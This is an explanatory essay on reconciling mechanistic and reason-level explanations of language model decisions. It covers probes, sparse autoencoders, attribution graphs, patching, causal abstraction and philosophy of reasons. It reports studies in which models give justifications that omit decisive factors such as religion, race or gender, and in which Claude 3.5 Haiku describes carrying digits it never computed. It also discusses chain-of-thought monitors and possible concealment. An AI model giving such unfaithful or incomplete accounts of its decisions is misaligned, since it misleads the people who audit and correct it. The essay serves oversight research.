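# When Mechanistic and Reason-Level Explanations of a Model's Decision Disagree

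## Two kinds of explanation for what a model did

People can explain an AI language model's decision in two ways. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal states and steps of computation that produced the decision. A reason-level explanation describes what the model took to be true and what it was trying to do, which is how people usually explain each other's decisions. The two explanations often agree, but sometimes they conflict, and whoever is responsible for the model then has to work out which to believe.

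Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen applications for small loans. A baker asks for $18,000 to replace an oven, and the model rejects the application. Its written answer cites the baker's debt repayments, which already take up 41% of the baker's income. This is a stated reason, meaning one the model gives in its own words, either while working towards the answer or when asked afterwards.

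An auditor at the bank is less sure. The auditor takes two thousand old applications, copies each one with only the applicant's postcode changed, and runs both versions through the model. The model rejects applicants from one district noticeably more often, though its answers never mention the district. The auditor concludes that the model treats the district as a sign of risk. This is an inferred reason, meaning one that an observer attributes to the model because it best explains and predicts the model's behaviour.

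An engineer with access to the model's internals starts from the baker's application alone. The engineer finds a pattern in the internal numbers that appears whenever a text mentions the district, traces how much it adds to the score for the word "reject", and sees that the model approves the loan when the pattern is removed. This is a mechanistic account, and it mentions no beliefs or aims. It also doesn't show that the stated reason was false, since the debts may have counted too, and a baker with fewer debts might have got the loan in either district.

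*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the auditor's part of the story. One language model proposed attributes that might sway a decision and wrote paired versions of each application, with and without the attribute. The researchers then tested whether decisions flipped in one direction more often than in the other, beyond what chance would explain. Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when rejecting one version, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio when approving the other. It cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness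 in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports the same omission in hiring. A signal of race or gender flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the written justifications mentioned race or gender.

An average like 3.7 points is solid evidence about the model but weak evidence about any one applicant, because most decisions do not flip and those that do can flip in either direction.

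### How a model arrives at a word

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Software adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the end of the text and runs the model again. Writing a rejection letter takes a few hundred repetitions of this loop. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) reduced a mortgage decision to a single step by allowing the model only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny. They took the higher-scoring letter as the decision and the gap between the two scores as the model's confidence.

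Between the text and the scores lie the layers, 48 of them in Gemma-3-12B, the Google model at the centre of that study. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the position where the verdict will appear can hold something about an income given three lines earlier. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. If *h* stands for the list at one position:

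*h* after layer *n* = *h* at the start + everything the attention and MLP steps added in layers 1 to *n*

The list of numbers at one layer and one token is called an activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this running sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts. The numbers come without labels, and most of the work is figuring out what they represent.

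Many models also write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model typically writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 from Pythagoras' theorem, and adds the three sides to get 30. Each token it writes goes back in as input, so it can use the 13, which is one way writing out steps can improve answers. But the same loop produced both "30" and the sentences before it, and nothing in the loop forces those sentences to list whatever affected the scores. If the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, the model may copy the 32 and never mention the hint.

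In any case, what an overseer reads may be quite different from that text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the activations, the raw chain of thought, a summary or filtered version that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation in the user's interface. A summary can omit the original's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

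### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. For the loan model, the engineer would collect activations from applications inside and outside the district and fit a weighted sum of the activations that tells the two groups apart. If this works on new applications, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives an example from hiring, where a model may register a candidate's demographic group internally without this affecting its recommendation. It can also be unclear what a probe has picked up. Li and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-14B its own earlier analyses of computer code and trained probes to tell whether an analysis contained a given step, such as tracing where data flows. The probes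 scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the words of the analysis did about as well.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search without a list. A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is that models pack in more concepts than they have numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that stretches each activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that are not. Training minimises

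(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total size of the active entries)

where λ sets how strongly to favour short descriptions. Many of the entries turn out to be features, patterns in the activations that researchers can tie to a recognisable concept or role. They name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation, and the rebuilt activation is only an approximation of the real one. Some differences also resist the method. Tripathy and Buckmann knew that their model's activations differed with the race that an applicant's name suggested, but could not attribute the difference to specific features.

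An attribution graph maps which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these graphs from a replacement model, a version of the original in which a large set of learned features replaces the MLP layers. For each prompt, they fix the attention patterns at their original values and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features miss, so that the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. The strength of a link is then the source feature's activity times the weight of its connection to the target, and the links into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

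*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operated in parallel. The graph does not explain why attention moved information from one position to another, or what the error nodes contain. The errors can be large. Without corrections for them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

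The test of an explanation is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The auditor changed the input by swapping postcodes. In the Dallas case, the researchers changed the model's internal state by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Ablation removes part of an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to measure how much the output depended on it. Because any damage to a model can change its output, the result should be compared with the effect of ablating something else. Li and colleagues ablated the direction that their probe had linked to spotting a vulnerability, and DeepSeek-14B changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Ablating random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts.

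Steering adds something to a model's activations. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White Americans, and found no gap in the model's approvals. They then took the average difference between the paired activations and added multiples of it, up to 40 times, to the activations for single applications. At sensitive layers, steering in one direction reversed nearly all decisions, while steering in the other reversed few. So information about race could change the model's decisions, although it did not produce a gap on ordinary applications. Steering shows what an internal state can do when it is strongly amplified, but not whether it has the same effect in normal use.

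Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part's activations with the saved values, and checks whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". A shift suggests that the overwritten part handles the landmark. This comparison doesn't reveal parts that handle English grammar, because both prompts have the same grammar.

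Patching from a run where the behaviour fails into one where it works shows which parts are necessary, and patching the other way shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two parts can do a job alone, breaking just one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that that part had no role.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. As a result, a finding about a model's internals reads like a stated reason.

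### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. People who cannot see the process can only rate plausibility, so Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs.

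Whether an explanation is faithful is also separate from whether the reasoning it describes is correct. Repayments at 41% of income might be a good reason to refuse the baker, and the one a careful loan officer would give, without being what caused the model's refusal. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a model can reach the conclusion of a sound argument by some other route. A model can also reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, which makes the explanation faithful even though the reasoning is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* would exclude that case, because it counts an explanation as faithful only if the reasoning is also procedurally correct. Keeping faithfulness and correctness separate seems better for oversight, because overseers want accurate reports of bad reasoning.

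An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

For overseers, the relevant kind of usefulness is monitorability, which is whether a human or automated monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought or response better than a simple baseline does. Li and colleagues found that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. In the code study, ablation had given some evidence that the stated analysis was linked to the verdict. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer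 and a reference answer, graded only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. In a second study, some factual questions included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but its success owed little to the chain of thought, since a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Seven internal analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unknown.

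*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes the possibility that a model's reasoning is itself distorted to favour what the model is going to do anyway. Even if the chain of thought reports this reasoning faithfully, it can still lead a monitor to judge a harmful response safe.

Measurements further blur the distinction between the two kinds of explanation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) characterises faithfulness as accurate description of the model's internal computation, but measures it by how much the chain of thought helps a reader predict the model's answer to a similar question. This is a reasonable test of a reason-level account, but it doesn't involve examining the model's internals, so an explanation could do well by naming what the model responds to and still get the steps wrong.

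### Who has to decide

An overseer is anyone who must judge a model's decision and act on that judgement, whether a developer, auditor, monitor or regulator. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the work as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. At the bank, an auditor has to say whether to release the loan model, a monitor has to decide whether to hold the baker's rejection for a person to review, and after a complaint an investigator has to decide whether to report the matter to a regulator.

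The investigator can clear the model if the debts explain the rejection, but if the district does, the bank will have to restrict the model to other work or retrain it. A bank that wrongly trusts the stated reason might retrain the model to weigh debt differently and leave the district's effect in place, while one that acts on a probe alone might withdraw a model for holding information it never used. Such a model could still produce biased decisions under a different prompt. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiments, a second language model reworded the prompt step by step and brought out significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even when it wasn't explicitly asked for a biased result.

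## When explanations at different levels can both be true

Before asking which of two explanations to believe, an overseer should check whether they conflict. "The baker's debts are too high" and "this pattern of internal numbers raised the score for 'reject'" are both true if the pattern is how the model represents the debts. If the pattern instead represents the baker's district, the model's stated reason omits a factor in the decision. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued for decades about how explanations of people's behavior in terms of reasons relate to explanations in terms of the brain, and several of their positions have reappeared in work on language models.

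### Three levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that people can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which performs addition, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the items. Knowing that a register adds doesn't tell us how it stores numbers, since two registers could do so differently.

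Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They place the training objective at the computational level, conclusions drawn from a model's errors at the algorithmic level, and circuits and activations at the implementation level. Explanations at different levels can still conflict. When researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. This gap would be hard to explain if the model were simply counting, but it makes more sense given that the model learned by predicting text, where 30 presumably appears more often than 29. "It counted the letters" is a claim about what the model was doing, not about its circuits, and errors like these are evidence against it.

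The scheme also fits language models less neatly than it fits cash registers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers already know the hardware, the code and the training objective, which seems to cover all three levels. Yet engineers still can't predict much of what models do, because the procedures that matter are encoded in billions of parameters set automatically during training. Reasons can also belong to more than one level. "The debts are too high" implies little about the model's steps, but a model's description of how it added two numbers is a claim about its algorithm, which researchers can check.

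### Reasons as causes

In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not cause anything. On that view, as *Reasons, actions, and the will* explains, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative to causal explanation, in which we explain an act by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible. If reason-level explanations did only this, they could hardly conflict with mechanistic ones, since only the mechanistic explanations would be about causes.

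Donald Davidson overturned this consensus with a 1963 essay, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He starts from the primary reason, which combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. A reason explains an action only under a particular description. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are all the same action, but his wish for light explains it only when it is described as turning on the light, not as alerting the prowler.

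Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. An account of his reason must also explain what makes it true that he exercises because he wants to lose weight. Showing that the exercise fits into a larger pattern in his life is not enough, since it might fit just as well if he were exercising for some other reason. Davidson concludes that the primary reason must be the action's cause, because nobody had offered another good account of this connection.

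Davidson argues that a reason may cause an action even if no strict law connects what people want with what they do. Critics objected that causation requires laws, but the relevant law can describe the events in other terms. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. A law covers this case, but it isn't about newspaper pages. Similarly, the law connecting a reason to an action may be stated only in terms of neurons or chemistry. Both explanations of a decision can then be true because they describe the same cause in different terms.

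If reasons are causes, people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson gives the example of someone who wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, poisons him, and is mistaken about which motive led to the act.

Even when a matching reason causes an act, the agent may not have acted for that reason. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses a later example of Davidson's in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His want and his belief caused this, but he didn't do it intentionally. The reason has to cause the act in the right way, and it has proved hard to say what that way is. The loan model could have a similar fault. It might register that repayments take up 41% of the baker's income, and this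 might push it towards rejection only because postcodes in a district it penalises also begin with 41. Changing the debt figure would then change the decision, although the model had not rejected the baker for being in debt.

### Justifying, motivating and explaining

People use the word "reason" for three things. A justifying reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is one that the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is anything that helps explain the act, including things the agent never considered. In the baker's case, the high repayments may justify a rejection. They were also the model's motivating reason if it rejected the baker because it judged the debts unaffordable. If loan officers once turned down most applicants from the district, and the model learned from their files, that history would help explain the rejection without being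 a motivating reason.

A motivating reason can also be mistaken. A man who stamps on a stranger's foot because he wrongly thinks the stranger stepped on his has a motive but no justification. Philosophers disagree about what his reason is. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts Davidson's view that reasons are mental states of believing and wanting with the view that they are the things believed or wanted. The difference is easy to miss in a model's answers, since "The debts are too high" is a statement about the baker, not the model.

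Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that models' explanations were never meant to trace a mechanism. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. People don't report the activity of their neurons either, so Choi thinks models' inability to report their activations doesn't show that they can't explain themselves.

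This works for justifications. A borrower who wants to know whether the bank had grounds to refuse can use a sound justification wherever it came from. An auditor, however, wants to know which consideration the model acted on, and if Davidson is right, that is a causal question even when the answer mentions no activations. Choi accepts that the explanation comes from another round of next-token prediction, with the original answer now part of the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this later computation may not use the representation that drove the decision. It could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

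### Whether reasons need a matching mechanism

A reason could be a cause without matching anything an engineer would recognise as part of the model. Fodor (1974) argued for something like this in psychology. He denied that psychological theories must reduce to physical ones, which many philosophers had inferred from the fact that everything psychology studies is physical. His best-known example, which Elffers (2019) quotes in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, is money. People can pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, and these have no physical property in common that makes them payments. Economics can therefore have laws about payments that correspond to no law of physics, although every payment is a physical event. By the same argument, two language models could both treat the baker's debts as unaffordable through quite different activations, and one rule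 about how models treat debt might hold for both.

Sober (1999) criticises this argument in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. He separates the claim that physics can explain every law of a higher-level science from the claim that it can explain every single event that such a science can explain. The money example seems to threaten only the claim about laws, since each actual payment happens in some particular way that physics could explain. Overseers often have to explain one decision made by one model, and how that model reached it is still relevant even if another model might have reached it differently.

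Fodor also held that beliefs are structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, thought this claim went beyond the evidence. He counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. He prints grids of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white, and adds different amounts of random noise. Describing one of the cleaner grids as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes less information than listing every dot, so the pattern is real despite the exceptions. With enough noise, listing the exceptions takes so much information that the description is no shorter than the full list, and the pattern is no longer there.

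Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in behaviour. We find them by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts sensibly given what it believes and wants. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats it as a chess player only has to work out the best move. This shortcut sometimes fails, and when the two methods disagree, the prediction from the rule is the correct one. But that prediction usually takes far too much computation to be practical.

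The patterns can have causes and effects of their own. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to the people who see it predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. A system also does not have to contain a written-out version of the rules it follows, just as a bird's wing does not contain a statement of aerodynamics. So an engineer who searches a model for a component that represents some goal and finds none has not shown that the model lacked the goal.

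A common complaint about this account is that it makes what someone believes depend on who is interpreting them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett as wanting to settle such questions pragmatically, without asking whether the object really has beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett's work but expects many people to find it too dependent on the interpreter. Dennett accepts much of this complaint. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behavior well over the years, but each makes some mistakes. At one point Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can attribute the error to noise, as Brown did with earlier errors. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella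 really had.

Paul Churchland went further. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he treats everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory so defective that neuroscience will eventually replace it instead of explaining it in other terms. He describes what a person says as a "one-dimensional projection" of a brain state that has more dimensions. A model's sentence about debts would similarly compress thousands of numbers into a few words, and those words might correspond to nothing in particular. If so, asking for the model's real reason would make little sense.

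Dennett replies that a description of every neuron would predict more, but would be so cumbersome that people would have little reason to switch. He says it is only a hunch that neuroscience will find something both better and usable. Lecture notes on Churchland for the course *PHL471* discuss another objection, that talk of beliefs not only describes people but also sets standards for how they ought to reason. Churchland answers that such standards would survive in new terms. Overseers do not yet have a replacement for talk of beliefs and aims, and without such talk they would lose most of their ability to predict what a model will do in a new situation.

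Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel accept higher-level explanations but hold that these must be consistent with the underlying mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) set out this view for AI in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Mechanists distinguish explanations that capture this causal structure from descriptions of what a system does. Studying behaviour still helps, because it shows what needs explaining and can suggest a sketch of the mechanism, which later work fills in or corrects. Holtzman and Tan (2025) give behaviour even more weight in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that scientists who found an intelligent alien species would learn things from simple card games that they would not learn from dissection.

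The mechanists hold that a reason can predict a model's decisions well and still be wrong. Suppose the model's explanation includes a comparison of the baker's repayments with the baker's income, but nothing in the computation combines the two figures. Then the comparison did not happen, even if the model's decisions look as though it did. Dennett could agree that no comparison happened, since a comparison is a step in a process, and still hold that the model was trying to avoid bad loans.

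Researchers partly choose what counts as the mechanism. A neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at another, and mechanists don't treat the lower level as more real. Williams and colleagues doubt there is one true way to divide a model into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the settings researchers choose, and which version is more useful may depend on whether they want to control the model's outputs or detect deception. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object that the concepts in such accounts often come from the people doing the explaining, and that readers can mistake them for the model's own. Interventions can expose some of these mistakes.

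### Which level makes the difference

Interventionists such as James Woodward hold that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. This allows causal claims at several levels to be true at once, though some are more informative than others. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, but "because it was red" is a better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too. Philosophers call an explanation proportional when it includes what made the difference and leaves out detail that didn't.

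List argues that an agent's beliefs and desires can be difference-making causes in this sense. Suppose the model would have rejected the baker given any of thousands of slightly different activations that represent the baker's debts as unaffordable, but would have approved the loan if it had represented them as affordable. Then citing the exact activation is like citing scarlet, and the reason-level account is the better causal explanation. List makes this kind of control one of three conditions for free will, along with acting on beliefs and goals and having alternatives to choose from. He would apply the same conditions to people and AI systems, and does not try to settle whether any current system meets them.

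One objection is that the activations are already enough to produce the output, so a belief can't make a difference. But when a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being red makes a difference even though its being scarlet is enough to cause the peck. This suggests that a belief can make a difference too. A more practical difficulty is that researchers can't change a model's belief directly. They change an input or an activation, which may also change something other than the belief.

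A stated reason may also fail to identify what would make a difference. Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic that uses a points system to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day:

score = 1 (abnormal ECG) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear non-cardiac cause)

At a clinic, patients who score 2 or more go on the fast track. Someone over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient moves to the fast track, so the staff can say exactly what changed the decision. The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track for a patient and gives sensible reasons. A doctor asks what it would recommend if the troponin result were normal and everything else stayed the same. The chatbot answers that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean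 towards the fast track. The doctor has no fixed rule to check this answer against, and can find out what the chatbot would do only by changing the result and asking again.

### Five kinds of apparent disagreement

When a stated reason and a mechanistic account seem to disagree, at least five things may be going on. The examples are all about the baker.

| What is going on | Example | Can both accounts be true? |
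|---|---|---|
| The accounts answer different questions | The model cites the debts, and the engineer finds the features that represent the debts. | Yes |
| The reason misdescribes the process | The model writes that it compared repayments with income, but it never used the income figure. | No |
| The reason omits a cause | The debts and the district both counted, and the model cites only the debts. | Yes, but the reason is incomplete |
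| Several causes were each enough | The debts alone would have led to rejection, and so would the district alone. | Yes |
| The model has no single settled belief or motive | The model's reasons change with the wording of the question, and no one account of its aims predicts its decisions best. | There may be no single reason to report |

If two accounts only answer different questions, they should predict compatible results when something changes. Lowering the baker's debts and suppressing the features that represent high debts should both make rejection less likely. Accounts can also differ in how much of the process they cover. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates explanations of a model's scores for a single token from explanations of the software system that writes a whole reply. An engineer might correctly trace the word "reject"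 to a sentence the model had just written, while the chain of thought shows how the model came to write that sentence.

Whether a reason misdescribes the process depends on how much detail it gives. If the debts caused the rejection, "I rejected the application because of the debts" is true, but "I compared the repayments with the income" could still be false, because it describes a step the model may not have taken.

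Omissions are harder to judge because every explanation leaves something out. As Davidson notes, a sailor who says they are easing one sail to stop another from backing need not add that they want to stop it. An omission matters to an overseer if knowing about the missing cause would change what they do, as it would with the district. How the omission came about also matters. *What Would Falsify It?* considers a case where changing a feature changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions that feature. The model may not have used the feature when producing the explanation, or it may have used the feature and left it out. The second case is closer to concealment, but the transcripts would look the same in both, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

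When several causes are each enough, an auditor who changes one input at a time can go wrong in the same way as a researcher who breaks only one of two redundant parts. Suppose the model follows this rule:

reject if the debts are high OR the applicant lives in the district

The baker meets both conditions. Lowering the debts changes nothing, and neither does changing the postcode. Only changing both gets the loan approved.

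The claim that a model had no settled belief or motive needs the most evidence. The case of Brown and Jones shows how this could happen, but Dennett also thinks that some interpretations are wrong. One sign of a wrong interpretation is that its defenders have to add increasingly far-fetched claims, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. An overseer should therefore test competing accounts of a model where their predictions differ, and conclude that there is no settled motive only if no account predicts better than the others over many cases.

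## Checking a stated procedure against the computation

A model's explanation is easiest to check when it describes a procedure, because each step implies something about what the model computed and in what order. For example, "I carried the 1" implies that the model added the ones column first and used the result in the tens column. Researchers can look for that dependence inside the model, and if it isn't there, the explanation is wrong.

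### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method schools teach, writing that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in the tens column.

The attribution graph for the answer shows a different method, with two main parallel paths. One path estimates the total. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for totals near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 feeds into a feature for totals ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

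To find out what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted this activity on a square with one number along each side. A feature for rough totals appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid. These plots are better evidence for a feature's name than a handful of passages that activate it strongly, because they cover every sum in this range.

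The model's explanation is partly correct. The model did add the numbers, and it did combine the 6 with the 9, although that step passed on only that the total ends in 5, not the intermediate result 15. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. The path that determines the tens digit uses the approximate size of the full numbers.

The model might have used one method for a bare sum and another in conversation, so the researchers drew a graph for each and found the same features in both. They suggest that the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation comes from training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, many of which presumably describe carrying. It learns to do arithmetic through whatever parameter changes make its answers more accurate, and nothing forces its explanation to match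 the method it uses.

The graph comes from a replacement model that misses part of the computation, and that part could in principle contain a carry. The same team also suppressed features while the model did the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path, left the rough-size path mostly intact, and made the model answer 98. Suppressing the features for the final 9 made it answer 91. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers disrupted the rough-size path and left the last-digit path alone. In school addition the tens column depends on the ones column, so if the model were carrying, shutting down the last-digit path should also have disrupted the rough-size path. It mostly did not, which is further evidence against a carry.

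*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account of a model's arithmetic. It reports that language models represent each number as a point on a helix and add two numbers much as one adds angles on a clock face. The two accounts may describe a similar computation, since a helix has a straight component, which can track a number's size, and circular components, which repeat and can track something like its last digit. Adding angles on a clock face doesn't involve carrying either, so an overseer can reject the model's claim without choosing between the two accounts.

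Attribution graphs can also show intermediate steps where they exist. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of code that required the value of (4 + 5) × 3, and the model completed it with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but when other features indicate that more steps follow, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into features that use the 9 to reach 27. If the model had explained that it added first and then multiplied, this graph would have supported that explanation.

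### Turning the disagreement into a test

Deciding that a graph contains no carry still takes some judgement about what a carry would look like. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, replaces much of this judgement with a prediction. Williams and colleagues note that it formalises the idea that detailed and simplified descriptions of a network can serve different explanatory goals. The simplified description is an algorithm. Roughly, it is true of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network's internal state.

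*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives precise definitions. Researchers first write the proposed procedure as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. School addition, for example, has variables for the ones digit, the carry and the tens digit.

They then need an alignment map, φ, to locate each variable in the network. At each layer, φ turns the activation *h* into an equally long list of numbers and assigns separate blocks of that list to different variables. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change one block and convert the result back into an activation.

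The test itself is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to one variable's block. Researchers copy the block from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base:

new *h* = φ⁻¹(φ(*h* on the base), with one variable's block taken from φ(*h* on the source))

Researchers also make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives them a definite answer to compare with the network's. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

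accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tested)

Researchers rarely know the right map φ in advance, so distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs they did not use for the adjustment.

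The following swap is an illustration, not a published experiment. Let the base be 36+59 and the source 31+52, and suppose that researchers have found the block that holds the ones-column information. In the source, 1 and 2 make 3, with nothing to carry. If they copy this into the run on 36+59, the two accounts of how the model adds make different predictions:

| Account | What happens after the swap | Predicted answer |
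|---|---|---|
| Carrying | The ones digit is 3 and the carry is 0, so the tens digit is 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 | 83 |
| Two paths | The total is still near 92, and the last digit is 3 | 93 |

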